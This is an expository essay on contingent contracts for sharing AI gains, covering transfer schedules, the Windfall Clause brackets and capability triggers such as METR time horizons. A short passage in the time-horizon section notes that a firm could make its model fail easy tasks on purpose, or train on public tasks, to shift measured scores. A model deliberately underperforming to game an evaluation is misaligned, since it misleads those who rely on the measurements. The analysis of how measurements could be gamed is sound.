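# Contingent contracts that tie AI sharing terms to capability milestones and output

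## What it means to fix sharing terms before the outcome is known

A contingent contract fixes in advance what each party will pay or receive under each possible outcome. Insurance policies work this way, and so does a chief executive's pay when it is tied to the share price. Rival companies or states could use such a contract to agree on how to share the gains from advanced AI before any of them knows who will gain the most. Payments might depend on who first builds a system that passes a capability threshold, or on how much AI adds to profits or national output.

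### Three deals for two rivals

Suppose two firms, A and B, are racing to build advanced AI, and the race can end in four equally likely ways. Either firm may finish far ahead and take all the gains, worth $100 billion, or finish narrowly ahead and take $55 billion, leaving $45 billion for the other. Before the race ends, they could sign one of three deals.

Under a fixed sum, A pays B 10 whatever happens, perhaps because A looks a little stronger at signing. Under a flat share, each firm gives the other 20 percent of its own gains. Under the last deal, the payment depends on who leads and by how much. If the gap between the firms is 20 or less, neither pays. If the gap is larger, the leader pays the other firm 40 percent of the amount above 20. Each cell below lists A's final position first and B's second.

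| How the race ends | No deal | Fixed sum | Flat share | Payment set by the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead | 100 / 0 | 90 / 10 | 80 / 20 | 68 / 32 |
| A narrowly ahead | 55 / 45 | 45 / 55 | 53 / 47 | 55 / 45 |
| B narrowly ahead | 45 / 55 | 35 / 65 | 47 / 53 | 45 / 55 |
| B far ahead | 0 / 100 | −10 / 110 | 20 / 80 | 32 / 68 |

The fixed sum works badly in the bottom row, where A has gained nothing and must still pay the firm that beat it. The flat share always moves money to the loser, 20 after a rout and 2 after a close finish. Strictly speaking, it is also a contingent deal, since nobody knows the amount until the gains are in. With the payment set by the lead, the rate itself also changes with the outcome, so the leader pays nothing after a close finish and 32 after a rout.

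Neither the flat share nor the payment set by the lead changes a firm's expected gain, which is 50 with or without them. Both improve the worst case, which only matters to a firm that values its first billions more than its last. For illustration, if each firm values an ending at the square root of its gains, 100 is worth only twice as much as 25. The average value across the four endings is then about 6.0 with no deal, 6.9 with the flat share and 7.0 with the payment set by the lead.

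In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same argument about the United States and China. They suggest that each country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Both options give the same expected share, so the argument depends entirely on each country being averse to risk. That assumption is reasonable for money but shakier for power, since a government that wants above all to come first might take the gamble.

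Sharing might also slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who weigh the danger of deploying a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, against the fear that a rival will deploy first. When the second mover earns almost nothing, that fear pushes developers to deploy early. The pressure disappears as the second mover's share rises to half, and developers can wait for safety testing. This result assumes that the second mover will receive its share.

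Optimism makes such a deal harder to agree. Suppose each firm puts its own chance of leading at 70 percent, with a rout and a close finish still equally likely. A now expects 61 with no deal and 56.6 under the flat share. B expects the same, so both firms believe they would be subsidising the other. In ordinary business advice on contingent contracts, optimism helps the parties agree. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* recommends writing down the future each side expects, negotiating terms for each, and including both in the contract, so that each side in effect backs its own forecast. Under a deal that pays the laggard, each side instead bets against its own success. Confident rivals may still sign it, as careful drivers buy insurance, if they fear the outcome in the bottom row enough.

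### The parts of a contingent contract

Any such contract has six elements: the parties, the outcomes it distinguishes, a trigger or index, a transfer schedule, a body that checks, and a remedy for non-payment. A baseball contract contains all six on a small scale. In 2017 Fernando Tatis Jr., then an 18-year-old minor-league player, took $2 million from the firm Big League Advance in exchange for 10 percent of his future earnings (Times of San Diego, 2026).

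The parties were Tatis and the firm. The outcomes were all the careers he might have, ranked by how much he would earn. His earnings were the index, a measured quantity that determines the size of a payment. Other contracts use a trigger, an event that switches a payment or a right on or off. In a clause that Microsoft and OpenAI once signed, the trigger was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work). The transfer schedule is the rule that turns the trigger or index into an amount owed. Under his schedule, Tatis owed 10 percent of all his earnings.

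When he and the firm fell out, a retired judge sitting as arbitrator ordered him to pay $3.2 million that was overdue, plus $240,515 in attorney's fees. A court could uphold the award.

The example of A and B looked simple partly because it left out how to establish what each firm had gained from AI and how to make the leader pay. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher who worked on one proposal for sharing AI profits, was asked after a talk what could hold a firm to its promise once AI had made it richer and stronger than the law was built to handle. He suggested basing the agreement in a country with good rule of law and enough police to enforce it, but added that he did not expect the project to resolve the matter. An agreement between states would be even harder to enforce because no police force has authority over them.

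### Observable and verifiable

Economists call an outcome observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if a court or other third party can also establish it. Engineers at a laggard firm might use the leader's newest model for a week and become certain that it can do their jobs. Both firms would then know what the model can do, but a judge who had to rule on whether it "matches people at most valuable work" would hear opposing expert witnesses and have no agreed test. A capability that the leader keeps inside its own laboratory may not even be observable.

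The oil industry ran into this problem decades ago. Several firms often hold leases over one reservoir, and since oil flows, each has a reason to pump quickly before its neighbours do. This rush lowers the reservoir's pressure and leaves much of the oil in the ground. The firms would all gain if a single operator ran the field and they divided the revenue by a formula, which is called unitization.

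Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied why firms often failed to agree on the formula. Acreage and past production are easy to measure, but the value of a lease also depends on the rock and oil beneath it. To assess these, each firm relied on its own engineers' judgment and on company records that outsiders could not check. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

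Contracting parties can avoid such fights by choosing a quantity that an outsider can count, such as Tatis's salary, even if it only loosely tracks what they care about. It is much less clear whether AI offers an equally good measure.

### Before and after the leader is known

Ex ante means before the outcome is known, and ex post means after. The timing matters because, ex ante, each side might end up paying or being paid. This is why *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) frames its proposal, a pledge by AI firms to donate much of any extremely large profits, as an ex ante commitment. WNMU-FM (2019) reported a simple version in minor-league baseball, where a company called Pando invites players to form a pool in which whoever makes it big passes some of his earnings to the others. A player who signs does not know whether he will pay or be paid, so he has little reason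 to argue for terms that favour the stars or the failures.

Oil fields offer evidence on a larger scale. On federal land, firms typically unitize while they are still exploring, sharing costs and returns by acreage. As drilling proves parts of the field, only the leases in the proven area share in the returns. No firm knows at signing whether the rule will favour it. Oklahoma and Texas allowed unitization only after firms had developed the field, when each already knew something about its own lease. In 1975, fieldwide agreements covered 82 percent of oil output in Wyoming, which is largely federal land, compared with 38 percent in Oklahoma and 20 percent in Texas.

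The three also differed in how much agreement they required. Federal units formed by majority rule, Oklahoma could compel everyone to join once holders of 63 percent of the acreage agreed, and Texas required unanimity. Oklahoma's firms bargained late but could not hold out forever, so its results give a rough idea of the effect of compulsion alone. After allowing for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that Oklahoma's rules raised the unitized share by 14 percentage points over Texas in 1975, and by 37 on average since 1948. The figures for Wyoming were 59 and 58.

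Federal law also rewarded unitization with longer leases and an exemption from acreage limits. The older federal fields are therefore the most useful comparison, because the same rewards applied there but drilling had come first. Negotiations in those fields dragged on and often collapsed, as they did in Texas.

AI developers may already be past the equivalent of oil exploration. Before drilling, oil leases look much alike, but a company with a strong unreleased model is like a firm that has already struck oil. Owners of the most productive leases were the most likely to stay out of sharing agreements and wait for a larger share. A developer that privately thinks it is ahead has the same reason to delay, and its rivals have reason to be suspicious if it seems eager to sign.

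People also read evidence differently once they know which side they are on. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and three colleagues, in which pairs of people negotiated over a $100,000 claim from a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed what a judge had awarded. Some learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading, others only afterwards, just before bargaining. Those who knew their role before reading settled less often.

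*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, across this series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. The bias can be reduced. When business students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of pairs without the exercise.

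The effect of knowing one's role may be modest, though. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction, and their statistical comparison leaned towards no effect. The oil fields are better evidence for early agreement, because the firms there had real money at stake and actual knowledge of their own leases.

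Signing early does not make the payment more attractive to the winner later. In the top row of the table, A accepted a possible payment of 32 before the race in return for protection if it lost. Once A has won, the protection is worthless to it and the 32 is only a cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, among states, the winner no longer has an incentive to share power once superintelligence exists.

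In 2021 Tatis signed a 14-year, $340 million contract with the San Diego Padres. On that contract alone, he owed Big League Advance about $34 million, 17 times what he had received from the firm. He stopped paying in 2024, according to Front Office Sports' *Arbitrator Says Fernando Tatis Jr. Must Pay Big League Advance Millions*. After losing in arbitration, he sued to void the deal, alleging that the firm was an unlicensed lender that had misled an unsophisticated teenager. A San Diego judge ruled against him in May 2026, and his lawyers plan to appeal.

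Whatever the merits of those allegations, the fair way to judge the price is by the odds on the day of signing, not by the 17 to 1 ratio. If he had never reached the major leagues, the firm would have lost most or all of its $2 million and nobody would have sued. But a player who has already succeeded has little reason to judge the price that way.

His lawsuit challenged the legality of the contract and the way the firm had sold it, not the amount he had earned. The loser of a bet can therefore still try to reopen the deal even when the outcome is easy to verify. This means AI sharing terms have to pass two separate tests. A third party must be able to establish the outcome on which the payment depends, and tying the payment to that outcome must weaken the wish to renegotiate, which means changing the terms after signing, by consent or under threat of breach.

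Terms that do better on one test can do worse on the other. The fixed sum requires no measurement of AI, but it leaves A owing 10 after a crushing defeat, when its wish to escape is easiest to understand. The payment set by the lead removes that grievance, but it requires someone to measure both firms' gains. It also makes cheating more profitable, because after a rout each billion the leader hides saves it 400 million, compared with 200 million under the flat share. And the leader owes the most when it has just finished far ahead and may be hardest to compel.

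## How an outcome is turned into a payment

How much a leader can save by hiding its gains depends on the shape of the transfer schedule. The simplest shape is a lump sum that falls due at a threshold. Suppose a firm promises to pay $50 billion in any year in which its profit reaches $1 trillion. At $999 billion it owes nothing. At $1 trillion it pays $50 billion and keeps $950 billion, and it would have to earn $1,049 billion to keep as much as it did at $999 billion.

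Marginal brackets avoid this drop. As in an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The same firm might promise 20 percent of its profit above $750 billion, which also comes to $50 billion when profit is $1 trillion. The table compares the two promises, in billions of dollars.

| Profit | Lump sum: pays | Lump sum: keeps | Bracket: pays | Bracket: keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
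| 999 | 0 | 999 | 49.8 | 949.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 50 | 950 |
| 1,020 | 50 | 970 | 54 | 966 |
| 1,050 | 50 | 1,000 | 60 | 990 |

A firm on course for a profit of $1,020 billion could spend an extra $21 billion on research before the year ends and report $999 billion. Under the lump sum, this saves it $50 billion, and it still has the research. Under the bracket, it saves $4.2 billion, much less than it spent. Brackets also lower the stakes of a dispute. If one auditor puts the profit at $999 billion and another at $1,001 billion, $50 billion depends on who is right under the lump sum, but only $0.4 billion does under the bracket.

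The drawback of the bracket is that a firm saves 20 cents on every dollar of profit above $750 billion that it hides. A firm that owes the lump sum and earns $2 trillion gains nothing by hiding a little, since it would have to hide more than half its profit to avoid the payment. For some outcomes, the payment has to be a lump sum. A system either passes a capability test or doesn't, and a pass gives no amount to which a percentage could apply.

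### When the first to cross pays

Rivals can agree to a lump sum that either of them might end up paying. Firms A and B from the earlier example might agree that whoever first passes a capability test pays the other $30 billion. This works well if one firm wins by a wide margin, because the split moves from 100 and 0 to 70 and 30. But after a close finish, the split moves from 55 and 45 to 25 and 75, so the winner gets a third of what the loser gets.

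A firm that expects a close race would then prefer to come second. It might hold back a finished system until its rival has announced one. The delay could be welcome if the firm spent it on safety testing, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the firm was testing or just stalling.

The firms could instead let the payment grow with the lead, say by $5 billion for each month until the second firm passes, up to $30 billion. A one-week lead would then cost the leader a little over $1 billion. The cap protects the leader from an open-ended debt, but the laggard gets no further compensation for any lead beyond six months.

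### Ceilings and options

A cap can also limit what the winner keeps. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI firm could let its shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it evenly among all humanity. He called this a windfall clause. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalls taking the name from Bostrom.

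Bostrom also described a version for states. If one state's GDP exceeded some very high share of world GDP, such as 90 percent, the excess would be divided equally among everyone. For example, if the world produced $200 trillion a year and one state produced $190 trillion of it, the ceiling would be $180 trillion. The state would owe $10 trillion, or $1,250 for each of 8 billion people.

The marginal rate is 100 percent above either ceiling, so the winner has no financial reason to produce more. The rate is zero below the ceiling, so a state with 89 percent of world output would owe nothing. Bostrom offered the idea as a starting point and thought it would need specific, verifiable terms. It is attractive because almost nobody expects to reach the ceiling, so signing costs almost nothing.

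An option pays only if the company's value rises above a set level. The laggard might hold the right to buy 5 percent of the leader at a price that values the company at $1 trillion. If the company is worth $800 billion, the right is worthless. If it is worth $4 trillion, the right is worth 5 percent of the extra $3 trillion, or $150 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds a warrant of this general kind. The leader can settle in shares, so it does not need the cash.

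Such rights can look far too generous in hindsight. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 at six cents a share and gained over $5.3 billion before tax. American courts judge company decisions by what directors could know at the time, so the researchers think a board could lawfully sign a windfall clause.

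### The Windfall Clause, bracket by bracket

The Windfall Clause has the most complete schedule that anyone has proposed for AI profits. The money would go to causes that benefit people in general, but two rivals could use the same schedule to pay each other. O'Keefe and colleagues begin with six conditions that a schedule should meet.

Transparency means that anyone should be able to check easily whether a firm has paid what it owes. Scale-sensitivity ties the amount to the size of the world economy, because a profit that looks huge today may be ordinary in 2060. Adequacy requires sums large enough to help with the problems behind the proposal, such as mass unemployment. Under pre-windfall commitment, firms pay small amounts before they become enormously rich. This tests the payment process while little is at stake, and a firm that has paid for years will find it hard to argue that it never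 meant the promise to be binding. Incentive alignment means that a firm should always be better off earning more. Competitiveness means that signing should not give an advantage to firms that refuse to sign.

One illustrative schedule bases a firm's payment on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP, the sum of all countries' GDP). The firm owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of GWP, 1 percent on profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP, 20 percent on profit between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on profit above 10 percent. The 1 percent rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity, and the 20 percent rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate.

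In the worked example, a firm earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The bracket boundaries are then $268 billion, $2.68 trillion and $26.8 trillion.

| Slice of profit, as a share of GWP | Rate | Profit in the slice | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
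| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away just under 10 percent of its profit, nearly all of it from the slice above 1 percent of GWP, so the bill depends heavily on the size of the world economy. The $268 trillion figure for GWP is an ordinary growth forecast, and the researchers acknowledge that advanced AI could push GWP higher. If AI doubled it to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion profit would fall just short of 1 percent of GWP, and the bill would drop from $488 billion to about $45 billion. The lower bill is defensible on the ground that the rest of the world would be richer too, but only if the extra output had reached the people the clause is meant to help.

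Taxes could break the incentive condition. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 essay, points out that the schedule counts profit before tax and that American law normally limits how much of a donation a company can deduct. If a government taxed a company at more than 50 percent, the tax and the clause together could take more than a dollar from each extra dollar in the top bracket. The essay recommends counting profit after tax instead. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow a well-designed global tax to replace the clause, though they admit it would be hard to define one in advance.

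### What NVIDIA would owe

Apple was the most profitable technology company in 2018. Its profits were about 0.06 percent of GWP, below the 0.1 percent threshold, so it would have owed nothing. The chip designer NVIDIA later reported net income of $59.7 billion for one quarter and $65.3 billion for the next, which ended in October 2026. If GWP is about $120 trillion, the threshold is $120 billion a year, and NVIDIA earned more than that in six months.

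At the pace of the latest quarter, NVIDIA would make $261 billion a year, or 0.22 percent of GWP. It would owe 1 percent of the $141 billion above the threshold, which is $1.4 billion. Operating income may be a better guide because the clause counts profit before tax. It is running at $310 billion a year, which would make the payment $1.9 billion.

Alphabet could rival NVIDIA's total for the year, but largely because of its shares in other companies. Stakes in firms such as SpaceX and Anthropic brought it $99 billion in the second quarter, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). In the third quarter, it lost $8.66 billion on its equity holdings, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A clause based on profit before tax would count such gains, so Alphabet could owe money just because investors valued Anthropic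 more highly.

The 20 percent bracket would start at $1.2 trillion, almost four times NVIDIA's current operating income. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a firm was unlikely to jump quickly from the lowest bracket to the 20 percent one, so it would have time to get used to small bills. NVIDIA's operating income more than doubled in the past year. If it kept doubling every year, which is far from certain, the company would reach the 20 percent bracket in only about two years.

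The total owed never jumps, but the rate rises from 1 to 20 percent at that line, which rewards firms for spreading profit evenly over time. With GWP at $120 trillion, a firm that earns $600 billion one year and $1.8 trillion the next owes about $136 billion over the two years. If it can report $1.2 trillion in both years instead, it owes less than $22 billion. Averaging profit over several years would remove most of this reward.

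O'Keefe told FLI that he had come to favour a trigger based on a company's stock market value, because firms have many other ways to move profit around on paper. A company has little reason to push its own share price down, but with this trigger it might owe a large sum in a year without profits. His team had settled on tax-like brackets because people would find them easy to understand. He said he would be very surprised if they turned out to be the right design, because the team had explored so few of the many possible schedules.

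### Would investors stay away?

The case for signing depends on the clause's apparently low initial cost. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting at roughly 10 percent a year, they put the present cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. This figure is sensitive to the discount rate, and at exactly 10 percent it is about $1 billion.

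Either sum is small for a company like Google. The clause matters more to a young AI company, because its investors may be paying for the same extreme outcomes that trigger it. Suppose two firms each have a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year. Otherwise, one will earn $50 billion from ordinary software and the other, a start-up, will earn nothing. The clause costs each firm an expected $4.9 billion a year, which is about 5 percent of the software firm's expected profit and about 10 percent of the start-up's. An investor should therefore pay about 10 percent less for the start-up than for an identical one that had not signed.

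O'Keefe and colleagues argue that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's present value. But a tiny chance of an enormous profit can make up most of a start-up's value, so the argument holds only for established firms.

As a remedy, they also suggest letting the firm issue new preferred shares with a claim on windfall profits that ranks ahead of the clause's recipients. This seems unlikely to help much, because ranking matters when there is too little money to pay everyone, and a firm with a windfall has plenty. To protect new investors fully, the clause would have to exempt their shares, but then a start-up could largely avoid the clause by issuing new shares. If the clause covered the original 80 shares and the firm later issued 720 more, the top rate would in effect fall from 50 percent to 5 percent.

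A better reply is that firms that refuse to sign also face risks. If one company captured a large part of the world's income while many people lost their jobs, governments might tax or seize much of it. To the extent that the clause replaces such a tax, investors lose nothing. The penalty would also disappear if every serious competitor signed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models developers' choices in such a competition. OpenAI raised billions while capping its investors' profits, though it later dropped the caps. O'Keefe conceded to FLI that the objection is probably true to some extent.

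Investors might also worry about who controls the money. A founder with a tenth of the shares normally gets a tenth of the profit. If half the profit went to charity, the founder would get only a twentieth, but might decide how to spend the charitable half. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that this would make winning the race more attractive to ambitious executives. It proposes naming the recipients in advance. O'Keefe has described one way to do so, a trust with everyone in the world as an equal beneficiary. The problem hardly arises in a contract between rivals, because the money goes to the company that is behind.

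### Does the money come too late?

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Sam Manning, a researcher on AI and labour markets, object that the clause starts to pay only once wealth and power are already concentrated. By then the company may be strong enough to overturn or ignore its promise. They also doubt that governments would let a company grow that large. The US government broke up the Bell System, America's telephone monopoly, whose revenue at its peak in the 1970s was less than 2 percent of US GDP.

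The brackets support Huang and Manning's point about timing. With GWP at $120 trillion, a firm that earned $1.2 trillion in a year would owe $10.8 billion, less than 1 percent of its profit. For still larger firms, however, they understate how much the clause would collect. They write that a firm with profits of 10 percent of GWP would give away about 1.81 percent of those profits, but the correct figure is 1.81 percent of GWP, or 18 percent of the profits. That would be about $2.2 trillion a year, or some $270 for every person on Earth. The firm would still keep more than four-fifths of its profit and the power that comes with it.

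O'Keefe and colleagues chose the late start deliberately, because firms might agree to a distant and unlikely payment. They see the clause as an addition to taxes and other policies that would take effect sooner. They also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies now and pay dividends from the beginning. Companies would get used to sharing early, but the fund would have to spend vast sums on shares, and many boards would resist it. Huang and Manning would rather spread the means of benefiting from AI, for instance by pooling computing power internationally.

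The bracket design does not require a late start. If the 20 percent rate began at profits of 0.1 percent of GWP, a firm with $1.2 trillion in profit would owe $216 billion instead of $10.8 billion. But NVIDIA's bill would also rise immediately, from $1.9 billion a year to about $38 billion. A company that already knows it would have to pay would have little reason to sign.

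## Capability thresholds as triggers

If a contract requires whoever first passes a capability test to pay its rival $30 billion, it must specify the test. AGI is a poor choice because there is no agreed way to recognise it. Researchers already track AI progress with benchmark scores, estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete, composite indices and measures of how well a model predicts text. Some laws instead use the amount of computation that goes into training a model.

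Companies usually publish capability scores to attract customers, so testers mostly watch for inflated results. But capability tests weren't designed to determine payments between rivals, and a contract that makes the leader pay gives both firms a reason to look weaker. If the contract instead rewards the first firm to cross a threshold, for instance with a larger share of joint profits, firms again have a reason to inflate their scores.

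### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A contract might set the milestone at 80 percent on a 200-question exam. This is easy to verify, since anyone with the questions and access to the model can repeat the exam, but luck matters near the threshold. A model that would answer 78 percent of all such questions correctly has about a 28 percent chance of passing any one exam. With five attempts, each on new questions, its chance of passing at least once is about 80 percent, so the contract has to fix the number of attempts. It also has to fix the wording of the prompts, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes can change results significantly.

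Benchmarks can also go from hard to nearly solved within months. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, compared two of Anthropic's models on five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of the time on four of the tasks. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, scored 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent on them. Rivals who had chosen these tasks as a distant milestone for payment would have owed the money almost at once.

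A trigger only has to work once, so it doesn't matter if the benchmark becomes useless afterwards. The larger danger is that a model passes long before the change the parties had in mind. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Similarly, a model that fails an accountancy exam will probably not replace accountants, but passing is only weak evidence that it will.

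Righetti recommends deciding first what evidence would convince people, then designing the test. For a sharing contract, that evidence might come from having the AI handle a company's real accounts alone for a month, then having auditors check its work. This trial would be slower and more open to dispute than an exam, but closer to what the parties care about.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses difficulty in human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. It fits a curve in which the model's chance of success is

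1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A contract would also have to name the required reliability. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent but only a little over one hour at 80 percent.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but any set of tasks can measure them only up to some length. In March 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. From that trend, a lawyer drafting a contract then would have expected a model with a 16-hour horizon in mid-2027. But in May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the tasks could no longer distinguish between the best models.

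METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on these tasks, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. A contract signed in 2025 with a 24-hour trigger would thus have depended on tasks that METR had not yet written. Such a contract would have to state whether a new version of the test counts, or name someone to decide.

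The estimates are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR had about 230 tasks, few of them long, and for some of the longest it had to guess how much time a person would need. METR's recalculations show that reasonable changes to the analysis also move the central estimate.

| How METR calculates the result | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
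|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

With a trigger at 12 hours, $30 billion would have depended on a one-minute difference. In the second row, the model's estimated horizon falls even though its results improve. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimate for long tasks. A firm that wanted a longer estimated horizon could in principle have its model fail a few easy tasks on purpose.

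METR thought the high scores in the third row were legitimate. A company can cheat by training its model on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done so. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem in RE-Bench. A court would still have to decide whether those tasks belonged in the test.

METR also corrected an error in its statistical method in March 2026, which lowered recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20 percent reduction equals about five weeks of progress. The contract needs a rule for corrections made after payment.

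Paying the same amount for each doubling would also mean paying the same for different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### Who crossed first?

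Suppose firms A and B agree that the first to reach a 24-hour horizon pays the other $30 billion. Testers estimate that A crossed on 1 March and B on 1 May. METR says its intervals are often "a factor of 2 in both directions", so A's true horizon on 1 March could have been from 12 to 48 hours. If it was 12, A needed another doubling and crossed in mid-June. If it was 48, A had crossed the previous November. B's possible dates run from mid-January to mid-August, so B may well have been first.

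A rough calculation of the odds treats the factor of two as a 95 percent interval, assumes that the errors for the two firms are independent, and ignores anything else the parties know.

| Measured lead | Chance that the apparent leader was really first |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 65% |
| 2 months | 78% |
| 3.6 months | 92% |
| 5.1 months | 98% |

Rivals less than 3.6 months apart cannot be ranked with much confidence. Even at 3.6 months, the chance of naming the wrong firm is about one in twelve, and that firm would pay $30 billion when it should have received the same amount. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wider still, running from a horizon of 5.3 hours, about four months behind the central estimate, to 66 hours, almost nine months ahead of it.

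The assumption of independent errors is probably too pessimistic, because both firms face the same tasks and a mistake in the estimates of how long those tasks take humans would shift both crossing dates in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those estimates could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Such an error could make both crossing dates wrong by four months without changing their order.

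Errors that affect only one firm do change the order. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent. A drop of that size would move A's date from 1 March to about 20 May, after B's.

The parties could pay for a better test. Quadrupling the number of tasks should roughly halve the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, to 1.8 months in either direction. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, which might cost about a million dollars. METR has to watch such costs, but two firms with $30 billion at stake could easily afford them. The firms would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them every year or two.

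They could also make the payment depend less on the ranking. Under the schedule that charges the leader $5 billion for each month of its lead, an error of 3.6 months changes the payment by $18 billion, much less than the $60 billion swing from naming the wrong winner. Requiring a minimum lead of, say, four months before anything is due would avoid most mistakes about the order, though the firms would then argue about whether the lead had reached four months.

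States may be easier to rank than firms. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That gap is almost two doublings, which is enough to rank the two countries reliably if the usual factor of two holds.

### Composite indices

A composite index avoids relying on one set of tasks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, or about one point every 22 days. At that rate, a two-point error in either direction would shift the date when a model crosses a threshold by about six weeks.

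An index can outlast any single benchmark because its maintainer can add harder tests as old ones stop being informative. The maintainer must then decide how much weight to give each new test. This is a technical matter for a research group, but for two firms near a trigger it determines who pays. The firms could freeze the formula at signing, but the index would eventually saturate. Otherwise, they could trust the maintainer to update it.

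Improving the index is also easier than improving everything the parties care about. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, partly because a computer can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. If the index relies heavily on tests in these fields, a firm could reach the threshold without a matching gain in, say, management or law.

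Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, yet Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra on these tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A contract that used a high index score as proof that AI can replace skilled staff would have paid out too early.

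### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by how well their models predict text. He wants the industry to agree on limits that no developer will cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Companies could use the same measure to trigger payments in their contracts.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Pachocki puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a 37 percent chance, and 0.76 means 47 percent. Pachocki expects further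 transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

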